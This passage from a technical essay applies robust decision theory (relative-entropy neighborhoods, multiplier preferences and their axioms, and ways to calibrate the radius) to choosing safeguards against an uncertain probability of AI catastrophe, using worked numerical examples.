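| Recoverable catastrophe | 40 | 8% | 1.70 | 13.6% |
| Permanent catastrophe | 100 | 2% | 4.77 | 9.5% |

The expected loss rises to 15.0, and the total probability of catastrophe rises to 23.1 percent. Another distribution in the ball has a higher total, 25.7 percent, because it raises the probabilities of recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophe by the same factor. Its expected loss is only 13.4, because most of that total is the probability of recoverable catastrophe. The distribution that maximizes an act's expected loss can therefore differ from the one that maximizes the probability of catastrophe.

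When the reference comes from a large simulation, an analyst can approximate the worst case by keeping the simulated runs and weighting each one by exp(λ × its loss). Watson and Holmes warn that the approximation gets worse as λ grows, since a few runs with very high losses get nearly all the weight.

### Losses without a ceiling

The method can fail if losses have no upper limit. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) shows that the worst-case expected loss is finite only if the reference probability of very large losses falls off roughly exponentially or faster. If it falls off as a power of the loss, the worst case is infinite for any radius above zero.

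Suppose the reference probability of a loss above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, so the expected loss is 2. Raising the probability of a loss above some large x to η/(2 ln x) uses at most η nats of relative entropy, so the new distribution stays within a radius of η. With a radius of 0.01 and x at one million, the new probability is 0.00036 and the expected loss is at least 360. With x at one billion, the expected loss is at least 240,000. The worst-case expected loss has no upper limit, because the loss grows much faster than its probability shrinks.

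Breuer and Csiszár also identify a borderline case in which the worst-case expected loss is finite but no distribution in the ball attains it.

Watson and Holmes avoid the problem by assuming that losses have a ceiling. They argue that an analyst can always impose one, such as the GDP of the United States for the losses of a single organization. The number of people alive is a natural ceiling on deaths, but there is no such obvious limit if the analyst also counts future generations. If the reference then has a heavy tail, the worst case will depend strongly on the ceiling the analyst chooses.

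### The upper probability of a catastrophe

With a single yes/no catastrophe, the loss takes only two values, and tilting multiplies the odds of catastrophe by exp(λ × loss). The size of the loss then has no effect on the worst-case probability, because λ adjusts until the distribution reaches the edge of the ball. The worst case is the upper probability, which is the larger of the two values of q that solve D(q||p) = η. There is no simple formula for q, but any spreadsheet can find it. For a reference of 10 percent and a radius of 0.1 nats, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.346, which corresponds to a probability of 25.7 percent. The table gives upper probabilities for five references at three radii, chosen only to show how the numbers behave:

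| Reference | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 72.7% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 25.7% | 49.5% |
| 2% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 12.7% |
| One in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 5.1% |

The first three references match the summit's median and LEAP's medians for rapid and slow AI progress. The ball reduces the relative differences between them. The summit's median is 12.5 times the lowest of the three, but at a radius of 0.1 its upper probability is about four times the upper probability for the lowest.

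Small radii have a surprisingly large effect. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, give a general approximation from which it follows that, near a radius of zero, the upper probability is about

p + √(2p(1 − p)η)

For a reference of 10 percent and a radius of 0.01, this approximation gives 14.2 percent, close to the exact 14.5. Because the effect grows with the square root of the radius, a radius one hundredth as large has about one tenth of the effect. Even a radius of 0.001 nats adds 1.4 percentage points to a reference of 10 percent, more than half of the 2 points needed to reach the safeguard's threshold of 12 percent. The approximation is inaccurate when the reference is small compared with the radius. For a reference of 0.1 percent and a radius of 0.1, it gives 1.5 percent instead of 3.7.

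The smaller solution of the equation is the lowest probability in the ball, and it corresponds to a negative λ. For a reference of 10 percent and a radius of 0.1, the lowest probability is about 0.09 percent and the highest is more than 25 percent. For a reference of 25 percent, the ball runs from 7.8 to 45.7 percent. At this radius, the ball around 2 percent includes zero, because lowering a probability from p to zero takes only −ln(1 − p) nats, which is 0.02 for p = 2 percent.

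In the safeguard example, the low end of the probability range doesn't affect the choice under the maxmin rule, because going without the safeguard is worst when catastrophe is most likely, and the loss from adopting it is always 12. The low end does matter if the acts are compared directly, and Watson and Holmes propose doing this by finding the range of the difference between their expected losses. With a reference of 10 percent and a radius of 0.1, the expected loss from going without the safeguard is between 11.9 units lower and 13.7 units higher than the loss from adopting it. Neither act is better throughout the ball, so the choice depends on the decision rule.

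For the earlier variant in which the safeguard fails with a probability of 0.5 percent, the worst cases are:

| Radius | Worst expected loss without safeguard | Worst expected loss with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 30.4 |

The maxmin rule selects the safeguard at every positive radius in the table, but the safeguard's advantage is smaller than it would be if the safeguard could not fail. At a radius of 0.1, the probability that the safeguard fails rises twelvefold to 6.2 percent, while the probability of catastrophe without it rises only 2.6-fold.

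If two safeguards cost the same and differ only in the probability of the same catastrophe that remains, using a ball of the same radius for both cannot change their ranking, because the upper probability always rises with the reference probability. Hu and Hong prove this for any problem of minimizing the probability of an event. A decision maker therefore needs the ball only when weighing the risk against something else, such as cost.

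### Very small probabilities

At a radius of 0.1, the upper probability q is less than twice the reference probability p when p is 25 percent, but about 12,000 times p when p is one in a million. When both probabilities are small, the relative entropy is roughly q × (ln(q/p) − 1). Making p a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9 to the logarithm, so a moderate reduction in q is enough to keep the relative entropy at 0.1.

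Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, derive how the upper probability behaves as an event becomes extremely rare, for a broad family of divergences. For relative entropy, it approaches η/ln(1/p). The approximation is poor at ordinary values. For a one-in-a-million event at a radius of 0.1, it gives 0.7 percent, compared with the exact 1.2 percent. But it does show how slowly the upper probability falls as p shrinks. For a one-in-a-trillion event at the same radius, the exact value is 0.47 percent.

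This makes strict safety standards very hard to meet. Suppose a regulator requires the probability of a catastrophe to be below 1 percent under every distribution in the ball. Hu and Hong show that this is equivalent to a stricter limit on the reference probability alone. At a radius of 0.01, the reference probability must be below 0.16 percent. At a radius of 0.1, it must be below about one in six million. No available method can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

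One can see this behavior as appropriate humility. A very low estimate for an event without precedent depends on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. If there is a 12 percent chance that it is wrong, and the probability of catastrophe in that case is 10 percent, the overall probability is at least 1.2 percent, whatever the argument implies. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, describe a similar problem for engineers who have 200 years of wind records and need to estimate the strength of a once-in-a-thousand-years storm. They have to extrapolate using assumptions that are difficult or impossible to check. In one of the paper's examples, the standard extrapolation severely underestimates an extreme value and a robust version covers it.

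But Blanchet and Murthy also think that relative entropy can be far too cautious about extremes. A ball of any positive radius around a standard model of extreme events contains distributions whose tails shrink unrealistically slowly, in some cases only logarithmically. Averages over those tails may be infinite. Blanchet and Murthy call such worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting" and prefer to have a choice of divergences, some of which allow much smaller increases in the probability of rare events.

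A radius that is reasonable for a speculative estimate can give absurd results for a well-established probability. If a lottery ticket is known to win one time in a million, a ball of radius 0.1 gives it an upper probability of 1.2 percent. Relative entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the upper probability would be the same for a speculative disaster estimated at one in a million. The decision maker has to express the difference in trust through the radius, and a radius that suits a guess about AI is much too large for a probability that follows from the rules of a lottery.

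Analyzing many remote scenarios one at a time can also lead the maxmin rule to recommend too many safeguards. Take a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a reference probability of one in a million and a loss of 100, and each preventable by a separate safeguard costing 1 unit. With a ball of radius 0.1 around each probability, every scenario has a worst-case expected loss of 1.2, so the rule recommends all hundred safeguards, at a total cost of 100. But the reference probability that one of the scenarios occurs is only one in ten thousand, and a single ball of the same radius around the whole distribution raises it to at most 2.3 percent. The worst-case expected loss without any safeguards is therefore only 2.3. The separate analyses overstate the total risk because each assigns the whole error in the reference to its own scenario, and the whole error cannot fall on every scenario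 at once.

The inflation therefore seems defensible for the total probability of AI catastrophe, because a very low estimate would rest on untested arguments. It is a poor basis for judging many remote scenarios separately. A decision maker who wants to protect against many of them should put one ball around the joint distribution and compare packages of safeguards.

### Why added detail does not change the upper probability

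As with the causal chain discussed earlier, the upper probability of an event at a given radius depends only on the event's total reference probability, even if the model distinguishes thousands of outcomes. Birghila and colleagues list as a standard property that discarding detail never increases relative entropy. So if a distribution over thousands of outcomes is within η of the reference in relative entropy, it remains within η when the outcomes are grouped into catastrophe and no catastrophe. Modeling the outcomes in detail therefore cannot raise the upper probability of catastrophe above the value from the two-outcome model.

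The detailed ball also reaches q, the upper probability from the simple calculation. Multiplying the probability of every outcome that involves catastrophe by q/p, and the probability of every other outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p), raises the total probability of catastrophe to q. The logarithm in the relative entropy takes only two values, so the sum reduces to the two-outcome formula, which equals η. Blanchet and Murthy find the same pattern for the worst-case probability of an extreme event, with one constant multiplier for outcomes in the event and another for the rest.

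This has the advantage that redrawing the model can't change the upper probability if the total stays the same. But it also means that the modeler's knowledge of the problem's structure affects the upper probability only through the total.

### A three-step pathway

Suppose a catastrophe requires three events. In the reference estimate, they are independent and each has a probability of 50 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. An ordinary sensitivity analysis might raise each event's probability to 70 percent, and the probability of catastrophe then becomes 0.7³, or 34.3 percent.

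Raising one step from 50 to 70 percent takes 0.0823 nats. Relative entropies add up when the steps are independent, so raising all three takes 0.247 nats. But a ball of that radius around 12.5 percent reaches 40.5 percent, about six percentage points higher than the sensitivity analysis. The difference comes from the outcomes in which no catastrophe occurs:

| Steps that happen | Reference | Each step at 70% | Worst case |
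|---|---|---|---|
| All three (catastrophe) | 12.5% | 34.3% | 40.5% |
| Exactly two | 37.5% | 44.1% | 25.5% |
| Exactly one | 37.5% | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| None | 12.5% | 2.7% | 8.5% |

When the probability of each step rises to 70 percent, the chance that exactly two steps happen goes up and the chance that none happens falls sharply. These changes add relative entropy without affecting the loss, because an incomplete pathway causes no catastrophe. Raising the probability of catastrophe to 34.3 percent requires only 0.158 nats, and the other 0.089 nats come from shifting probability among the harmless outcomes. The worst case keeps the harmless outcomes in their original proportions, so all of its relative entropy comes from making catastrophe more likely.

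In the worst case, each step on its own has a probability of 66 percent, which is lower than in the sensitivity analysis. Catastrophe is still more likely because the steps are no longer independent. Once two of them have happened, the third has a probability of 83 percent. A cause that the model leaves out, such as intense competition between AI developers, could make all three steps more likely together.

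The relative entropy of the sensitivity analysis, unlike the upper probability, depends on how the modeler describes the pathway. If the steps happen in sequence and the model stops at the first failure, it has no outcomes in which a later step happens after an earlier one fails. Raising each conditional probability to 70 percent then gives a relative entropy of only 0.180 nats, because the changes to later steps matter only if the earlier steps have happened. The reference probability of catastrophe is still 12.5 percent, and a ball of radius 0.247 still reaches 40.5 percent.

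The gap is smaller in the four-step chain considered earlier. Raising each of its conditional probabilities by 0.1 brings the total to 20 percent, at a relative entropy of 0.073 nats from the reference. The highest total within that radius is 23.5 percent.

Someone who is certain that the three steps are independent could exclude every distribution that links them. At a radius of 0.247, the highest remaining probability of catastrophe is exactly the 34.3 percent from the sensitivity analysis, because raising the three steps' probabilities equally is the most effective way to raise their product. The restricted set is no longer a relative-entropy ball, and it allows for errors in the individual steps but not for a common cause. Independence is one of the harder assumptions to defend for AI, because the same companies, incentives and technical methods affect every stage, so the higher figure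 from the full ball seems more sensible.

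## Using a penalty instead of a radius

A ball of radius 0.1 gives full weight to a distribution 0.099 nats from the reference and none to one at 0.101 nats. Few people's doubts about an estimate have such a sharp cutoff. Multiplier preferences avoid the cutoff by admitting every distribution q and subtracting a penalty from its expected loss. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy D(q||p), which measures how far q is from the reference p. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) interprets θ as the decision maker's trust in the reference. A high θ penalizes distant distributions so heavily that they hardly matter.

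### The value of an act

Economists usually state the rule in terms of utility. If an act has utility u, its value is the minimum, over all distributions q, of

(expected u under q) + θ D(q||p)

With losses in place of utilities, so that L = −u, the decision maker looks for the q that maximizes the expected loss minus θD(q||p). The identity behind the fixed-radius solution also solves this problem. Setting λ = 1/θ in it and multiplying both sides by θ gives

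(expected L under q) − θ D(q||p) = θ ln Z − θ D(q||q*), where Z is the average of exp(L/θ) under p

The left side is the quantity to maximize. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it disappears when q equals the tilted distribution q*. The maximum is therefore θ ln E[exp(L/θ)], with the average taken under the reference. In terms of utility, the value of the act is

−θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)]

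The worst case is again an exponential tilting of the reference, but the decision maker no longer has to search for λ because the choice of θ fixes it.

For an act with a sure loss of 15, the formula gives θ ln(exp(15/θ)) = 15, whatever θ is. For a risky act, it therefore gives the sure loss that the decision maker regards as equally bad, which we can call the penalized loss. As θ grows without limit, the penalized loss falls to the ordinary expected loss. As θ approaches zero, it rises to the largest loss with positive probability under the reference, as in Wald's rule.

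For a yes/no catastrophe, let Δ be the utility gap between the outcomes with and without it. Tilting multiplies the probability of catastrophe by exp(Δ/θ) relative to the probability of no catastrophe, so

worst-case odds = reference odds × exp(Δ/θ)

With a reference probability of 10 percent, a catastrophe with a loss of 100, and a θ of 114, the exponent is 100/114 = 0.877. The odds rise by a factor of 2.40, from 0.111 to 0.267, so the worst-case probability is 21.1 percent and the expected loss is 21.1. The relative entropy of this worst-case distribution is 0.054 nats. Multiplying it by θ gives a penalty of 6.1, so the penalized loss is 15.0. If a precaution costs 15 and removes the risk entirely, the decision maker is indifferent about adopting it.

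### Matching a penalty to a radius

In the fixed-radius problem, θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the relative-entropy limit. It measures how fast the worst-case expected loss rises as the radius grows. With a reference estimate of 10 percent and a loss of 100, θ is 216 at a radius of 0.0122 and 88 at a radius of 0.1. For a single act, each radius has a matching θ that produces the same worst-case distribution.

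The penalty and the radius correspond less closely when the decision maker has a choice to make. Hansen and colleagues prove that whenever an act and its worst case solve the fixed-radius problem, some θ leads to the same solution. Going from θ to a radius also requires that the result be the same whether the decision maker or the imagined opponent moves first.

A choice between only two acts can violate that condition. At a θ of 150, going without the precaution has a penalized loss of 13.6, so the decision maker declines the precaution, which has a loss of 15. The penalized loss is calculated at a worst-case probability of 17.8 percent, which has a relative entropy of 0.028 nats. But under a ball of radius 0.028, going without the precaution has a worst-case expected loss of 17.8, so the maxmin rule recommends the precaution. The two rules disagree because only the penalty form deducts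 4.2 (150 × 0.028) from the 17.8 before comparing it with 15.

The condition holds if the government can adopt any fraction of the precaution, with cost and protection both proportional to the fraction. At a θ of 114, the best choice is to adopt about 47 percent of it. The penalized loss is then 13.6, compared with 15 for adopting all or none of it, and the worst-case probability is exactly 15 percent. A ball that reaches 15 percent has a radius of 0.0122. At that radius all fractions are equally good under the maxmin rule, so the same choice is optimal for both problems. At any other radius the maxmin choice is the whole precaution or none of it, so partial precautions are more likely to be optimal under multiplier preferences.

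Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) write in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* that the penalty and radius forms imply different preference orderings but lead to the same decisions. The orderings differ because the multiplier that corresponds to a given radius depends on the act. A ball contains the same distributions for every act, but with a fixed θ the worst case moves further from the reference when an act has more at stake, so no single radius matches one θ across all acts.

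### How the verdict depends on the stakes

Suppose the decision maker chooses a θ of 114, at which the precaution costing 15 is just worth taking, and then uses the same θ for a decision ten times as large and another a tenth the size.

| Loss from catastrophe | Cost of precaution | Worst-case probability | Penalized loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10.8% | 1.04 | Refuse |
| 100 | 15 | 21.1% | 15.0 | Tie |
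| 1,000 | 150 | 99.9% | 738 | Adopt |

The reference probability is 10 percent in every row, and the precaution always costs 15 percent of the loss it prevents. Even so, the decision maker refuses the small precaution and would pay up to almost five times the price of the large one. The matching radius rises from 0.0004 nats in the first row to 2.29 in the last, which is nearly large enough for the neighborhood to include certain catastrophe.

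A fixed radius gives the same result at every scale. At a radius of 0.1 nats, the upper probability is 25.7 percent, so the worst-case losses are 2.57, 25.7 and 257, and all three precautions are worth taking under the maxmin rule. At 0.0122 nats, taking each precaution ties with not taking it.

The difference comes from what each rule adds to the expected loss. When θ is large compared with the losses, the penalized loss is roughly the expected loss plus its variance divided by 2θ. Hansen and colleagues find the same term in continuous time, where a decision maker with a penalty subtracts the variance of future value over each short interval, divided by 2θ. Multiplying all losses by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred. A small ball instead adds an amount proportional to the standard deviation, which grows only tenfold, as does the cost of the precaution.

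At high stakes, the penalized loss is approximately the full loss minus θ ln(1/p). It is never less than this, because making the catastrophe certain has a relative entropy of ln(1/p). For a loss of 1,000, the lower limit is 1,000 − 114 × 2.303, or about 737. For a one-in-a-million risk of losing 10,000, the deduction is 114 × 13.8, or about 1,575, so a decision maker with the same θ would accept a certain loss of more than 8,400 to avoid a risk whose expected loss is 0.01. Once the loss is many times θ, the reference probability has little influence on the decision.

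The rows of the table differ in what is at stake, with the unit of utility held fixed. If only the unit changes, rescaling θ by the same factor keeps the decision maker's preferences the same, as Strzalecki shows.

Caution that grows with the stakes has some appeal. Ellsberg's conservative chooser wanted it, and multiplier preferences fit that attitude better than a ball does. But they make caution grow too quickly, and the amount of caution depends on whether the losses are counted separately or together. Suppose a hundred agencies would share equally in a catastrophe's loss of 1,000 and in the precaution's cost of 150. Each agency compares a loss of 10 with a cost of 1.5 and, with a θ of 114, refuses the precaution. Together they would pay at most 104 for it. A single ministry with the same θ, counting the whole loss, would pay up to 738, even though the catastrophe and the evidence are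 the same.

A fixed θ therefore seems to me a poor choice for comparing AI safeguards of very different sizes. The decision maker can instead keep Δ/θ constant, which multiplies the odds by the same factor at every scale. For example, a factor of 2.40 raises a reference of 10 percent to 21.1 percent. But this requires a new θ for every problem, and the preferences no longer come from a single multiplier rule.

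### Unbounded losses and caps

The penalized loss is finite only if the average of exp(L/θ) under the reference is finite. This holds at every θ for normally distributed losses, but only when θ is large enough for a reference whose tail falls off exponentially. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, for example, the penalized loss is −θ ln(1 − 10/θ), which is 10.5 at a θ of 114, 13.9 at 20 and 26.4 at 11. It is infinite when θ is 10 or below. Hansen and colleagues therefore treat only values of θ above some lower limit as usable.

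The ball gives a finite answer under a weaker condition than the penalty does. Breuer and Csiszár show that the ball's worst case is finite as long as the average of exp(tL) is finite for some positive t, however small, whereas the penalty form needs that average to be finite at t = 1/θ. With the exponential distribution above, every radius gives a finite answer. If the tail follows a power law, no positive t works, so the penalized loss is infinite for every θ and the ball's worst case is infinite for every positive radius. Both rules then assign an infinite loss to every act that leaves such a tail in place, so neither can rank two safeguards that both leave some of it.

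Capping losses, the remedy described earlier, also makes the penalized loss finite, but the penalized loss then depends largely on the cap. In the earlier reference, a loss above x has probability 1/x². If losses are capped at 10,000, the ordinary expected loss is about 2, and the highest expected loss within a ball of radius 0.01 is about 12. At a θ of 114, the penalized loss is about 7,900, and doubling the cap to 20,000 raises it to about 17,700.

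Capping the loss assumes that every outcome beyond the cap is only as bad as the cap. If an analyst caps losses at the death of everyone now alive, the loss of all future generations adds nothing, and a safeguard that protects only those generations has no value. People who work on extinction risk disagree about whether that loss should count, so an analyst who sets a cap for mathematical convenience also takes a side. The analyst should at least report the result for several caps. If the recommended act changes with the cap, the disagreement about values matters more to the decision than the choice of θ or η.

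### The axioms

Multiplier preferences belong to a larger family. In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) characterize decision makers who value an act at the minimum, over all q, of its expected utility plus a cost c(q). The utility function represents the attitude to risk and c the attitude to ambiguity. Different cost functions give familiar rules:

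| Rule | Cost of a distribution q |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Zero for the reference, infinite for all others |
| Maxmin over a ball | Zero inside the ball, infinite outside |
| Multiplier preferences | θ D(q‖p) |

Most of the axioms for these variational preferences are the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, including uncertainty aversion and the standard requirements that the ranking is continuous and that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Maccheroni and colleagues weaken certainty-independence, the axiom about mixing both acts with the same sure prospect. In their version, if the decision maker prefers one act to another when both are mixed with some sure prospect, replacing that prospect with another in the same proportion must not change the preference, though changing the proportion may.

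The stakes example shows what the weaker axiom permits. Suppose a lottery with known odds, held after the catastrophe has or has not happened, gives a 90 percent chance of canceling all losses, including the cost of the precaution. This mixes each act with a sure loss of zero and so divides every expected loss by ten. Someone who was indifferent about the precaution now refuses it, since 1.04 is less than 1.5. Certainty-independence rules out this change, and it is hard to see why a lottery that treats both acts alike should affect the choice between them.

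The axioms for variational preferences leave the form of c almost entirely open, as Hansen and Sargent point out. Strzalecki found that adding one axiom, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, singles out relative entropy, provided that at least three mutually exclusive events matter to the decision maker. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequence whenever some event does not occur, the choice between them must not depend on what that consequence is.

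The result is surprising because the principle doesn't mention entropy. In outline, the proof first uses the sure-thing principle to show that the decision maker maximizes the average of some function φ of utility under a single probability distribution. It then uses weak certainty-independence to show that adding the same constant k to every utility never changes a ranking. So for every k, φ(x + k) must equal φ(x) times one constant plus another, and the only increasing, concave functions that satisfy this are straight lines and −exp(−x/θ). A straight line gives ordinary expected utility, and the exponential gives multiplier preferences. A penalty based on any other divergence would violate the sure-thing principle.

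The maxmin rule over a ball generally violates it too. Suppose three outcomes each have a reference probability of one third: a quiet period, an accident and a catastrophe. Policy X has no loss in a quiet period and a loss of 10 in an accident. Policy Y has a loss of 6 in both. Neither policy affects the catastrophe. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case expected losses are:

| Policy | If the catastrophe's loss is 0 | If the catastrophe's loss is 100 |
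|---|---|---|
| X | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Y | 5.2 | 57.9 |

The maxmin rule recommends Y in the first case and X in the second. When the catastrophe has a large loss, most of the available relative entropy in the worst case goes to making it more likely. The ratio of the accident's probability to the quiet period's stays near its reference value, so protection against the accident looks less worthwhile. Under multiplier preferences, the catastrophe adds the same term to Z for both policies, so its size can't affect the ranking. An agency that wants its choices about minor AI accidents not to depend on a catastrophe it cannot influence has a reason to prefer the penalty.

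### Distrust or risk aversion

Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, which complicates the claim that they express distrust of the reference. Ranking acts by −θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)] is the same as ranking them by the average of −exp(−u/θ), because the first is an increasing function of the second. The second is an ordinary expected utility, calculated with the reference probabilities and a more concave utility function. If all the uncertainty comes from one source, a decision maker with multiplier preferences therefore chooses exactly as a more risk-averse person who fully trusted the reference would.

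Control engineers knew this equivalence from Jacobson's work on exponential costs, well before the axioms. Hansen and colleagues add that when the order of moves doesn't matter, the robust choice is also optimal for someone who has ordinary preferences and believes the worst-case distribution. In the example of the partial precaution, that person would put the probability of catastrophe at 15 percent.

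In the original decision, someone with a θ of 114 would pay up to 15 to remove a 10 percent risk of losing 100. An observer cannot tell whether this person doubts the 10 percent or accepts it and strongly dislikes large losses. Observing more of their choices about AI catastrophe would not help, as long as every act depends on the same uncertain events.

A second source of uncertainty makes it possible to separate θ from the curvature of utility, as Ellsberg's two urns show. Strzalecki applies the exponential function only to bets on the unknown urn, and ordinary expected utility to bets on the known one. If utility is measured in dollars, a $100 bet on the known urn is worth $50, and the same bet on the unknown urn, at a θ of 114, is worth about $39. A more curved utility function alone would lower both values equally. Strzalecki therefore proposes using the price of the known bet to find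 the curvature of utility, and the gap between the two prices to find θ.

The same comparison works for catastrophes. Suppose an insurer estimates from long records that an industrial disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. If a decision maker would pay at most 10 to prevent that disaster but up to 15 to prevent an AI catastrophe with the same estimated risk and loss, they are treating the AI estimate as less reliable. Someone who would pay up to 15 in both cases is merely risk-averse.

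Even the difference between 10 and 15 can be interpreted in more than one way. Strzalecki notes that economists have explained Ellsberg's choices either by replacing the single probability distribution with something richer or by keeping it and assuming that people dislike variation from one source more than from another. Multiplier preferences fit both explanations. Someone might accept 10 percent as the probability of AI catastrophe and still dislike that uncertainty more than the insurer's.

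I think the claim that θ expresses distrust is reasonable when the decision maker applies θ only to poorly supported probabilities and would raise it if the evidence improved. The claim has little content when an analyst applies one θ to every uncertainty in a model, including those with well-measured odds. This objection applies less to the ball, because Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are the only variational preferences, apart from expected utility itself, that can be rewritten as the average of a transformed utility. An analyst therefore cannot reinterpret the ball's caution as extra curvature in the utility function.

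### Reasons for each form

Hansen and Sargent have used both forms for decades. Their lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) describe the fixed-radius problem as the one they are really interested in and the penalty problem as less interesting but easier to solve.

Their case for the radius is mostly about how to choose the parameter and whether to hold it fixed. Relative entropy is closely linked to how well data can distinguish two models, which gives the decision maker a way to pick a plausible radius, while θ has no natural value without reference to the utility function, the acts under consideration and the reference model. They also find it natural to hold the radius fixed when comparing plans. Holding θ fixed can mean considering a tiny set of alternatives for one plan and almost every possible distribution for another, as the stakes table shows. The fixed-radius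 rule also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

The argument for using a penalty is that it simplifies computation, especially when decisions are made in sequence. With a fixed radius, the decision maker must track how much relative entropy remains for future periods, which adds a variable to every step of the calculation. Hansen and colleagues point out that the penalty problem has no such variable. Each step requires only the exponential average of next period's value.

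The slides describe a three-step procedure that combines the advantages of the penalty and the radius. The analyst picks a θ and solves the penalty problem, calculates the relative entropy of the resulting worst case, and compares it with the intended radius. If they differ, the analyst tries another θ. This needs care when the options are few and indivisible. As the earlier two-act example shows, a θ matched to the worst case of one act may lead to a different choice of act than the ball would.

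For a single decision about an AI safeguard, the penalty has little computational advantage, since a spreadsheet can compute the upper probability for any radius. I would use the radius in that case and when comparing safeguards of different sizes. The penalty is more attractive for a long sequence of decisions, such as when to tighten or relax limits on AI development over several decades. The analyst should then report the relative entropy that the chosen θ implies for each policy, so that readers can see how far the worst case is from the reference.

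## Setting the size of the neighborhood

With a reference estimate of 10 percent, the upper probability of catastrophe is 14.5 percent at a radius of 0.01 nats and 49.5 percent at 0.5 nats. Two people who agree on the reference and the maxmin rule can still disagree about many safeguards because they allow for different amounts of error. The theory doesn't determine the radius. Watson and Holmes wrote in 2015 that the calibration of relative entropy "remains an open problem", even though people use it in many applications.

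Statisticians and economists have proposed several procedures for setting the size of the neighborhood. Depending on the procedure, the user needs an intuition about coin tosses, a long record of data, or a judgment of plausibility. For AI catastrophe, the long record is the hardest of these to get.

### The coin comparison

McCulloch (1986), in *Local Prior Influence*, wanted a way to tell whether a given relative entropy is big or small. His answer was to match it with a mistake about a coin. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability h, but the coin is actually fair. The relative entropy of the fair coin from the forecast is

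k = −½ ln(4h(1 − h))

and solving for h gives

h = ½(1 + √(1 − e^(−2k)))

A radius of 0.01 nats equals the relative entropy between a fair coin and a forecast of 57 percent heads. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a forecast of 71 percent, and 0.5 to 90 percent. As in the ball, the true distribution comes first and the forecast second. With the order reversed, the scale would stop at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because no coin has a larger relative entropy with respect to a fair one.

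McCulloch applies the scale to pairs of distributions that are hard to compare by eye. Two normal distributions with a variance of 100 and means of 0 and 3 are 0.045 nats apart, about the same as a fair coin and one that lands heads 64 percent of the time. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5 is 0.67 nats from one with mean 3 and variance 7, which corresponds to a 93 percent coin. He argues that such comparisons are fair because dividing any set of outcomes into enough discrete pieces leaves the relative entropy virtually unchanged. Watson and Holmes doubt that the coin comparison is a good way to calibrate continuous distributions in general. Their doubt matters little for whether a catastrophe occurs, because that outcome is binary, like a coin flip.

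To use the scale, a decision maker compares how wrong the reference estimate might be with an error in forecasting a fair coin. If the reference could be as wrong as a forecast that gives the coin a 60 percent chance of heads, the radius is 0.020 nats. For a reference estimate of 10 percent, the highest probability in the neighborhood is then 16.6 percent. If the comparable coin forecast is 80 percent, the radius is 0.223 nats and the highest probability is 34.8 percent.

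The coin comparison makes a radius easier to picture, but it provides no evidence about AI and so doesn't help anyone choose between 60 and 80 percent. It can also mislead when the reference is very low. Calling a fair coin 71 percent and increasing a one-in-a-million reference 12,000-fold both correspond to 0.1 nats, but few people would see them as mistakes of the same size.

### Detection error probabilities

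Economists who use robust control usually let data limit the radius. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes that a decision maker guard against wrong models that the available data can't easily rule out, and ignore any that the data would probably have exposed. The paper starts from rational expectations, the assumption that people in an economic model know the correct model. The usual defense of this assumption is that people would eventually notice any error, but that gives them an infinite record of observations. Real people have a short record, which many wrong models fit about equally well.

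To test a radius, the analyst finds the worst-case model within it. She then imagines a record of a certain length that is equally likely to come from the reference or the worst case, and chooses whichever model makes the record more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that she chooses wrongly. It is 50 percent if the models are identical and near zero if they are easy to tell apart. If it falls below some minimum, such as 20 percent, the worst case is too easy to tell apart from the reference, and the analyst shrinks the radius.

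If the worst case shifts the average of a normally distributed shock by w standard deviations in every period, the error rate after T periods is

Φ(−|w|√T/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, derives this formula and applies it to 235 quarters of American data on consumption. Anderson and colleagues give values for 200 quarters. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations leaves an error rate of 44 percent, a shift of 0.12 leaves 20 percent, and a shift of 0.4 leaves only 0.2 percent. A single quarter would leave an error rate of 48 percent for the shift of 0.12. The data are informative because the same small error recurs 200 times.

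Models that pass the test can still matter a great deal. QuantEcon's example uses an error rate of 3 percent, which allows a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations. The two distributions for a single quarter nearly coincide, but if consumption follows a random walk, the shift accumulates and leaves consumption about 25 percent lower after 60 years.

The lecture's figures also support fixing the radius instead of θ. The same θ produces very different error rates in two standard models of consumption growth, and one model needs a θ about five times smaller than the other to give the same error rate. QuantEcon's plots of the error rate against relative entropy coincide for the two models.

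Now consider AI catastrophe. Suppose its probability by 2100 is either 10 percent, as in the reference, or 25.7 percent, at the edge of a ball of radius 0.1, and that the yearly risk is constant for 75 years. The analyst chooses the higher probability if the catastrophe happens and the lower one if it doesn't. With p for the reference and q for the alternative, both over the period she observes, her average error rate is

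½[p + (1 − q)] = ½[1 − (q − p)]

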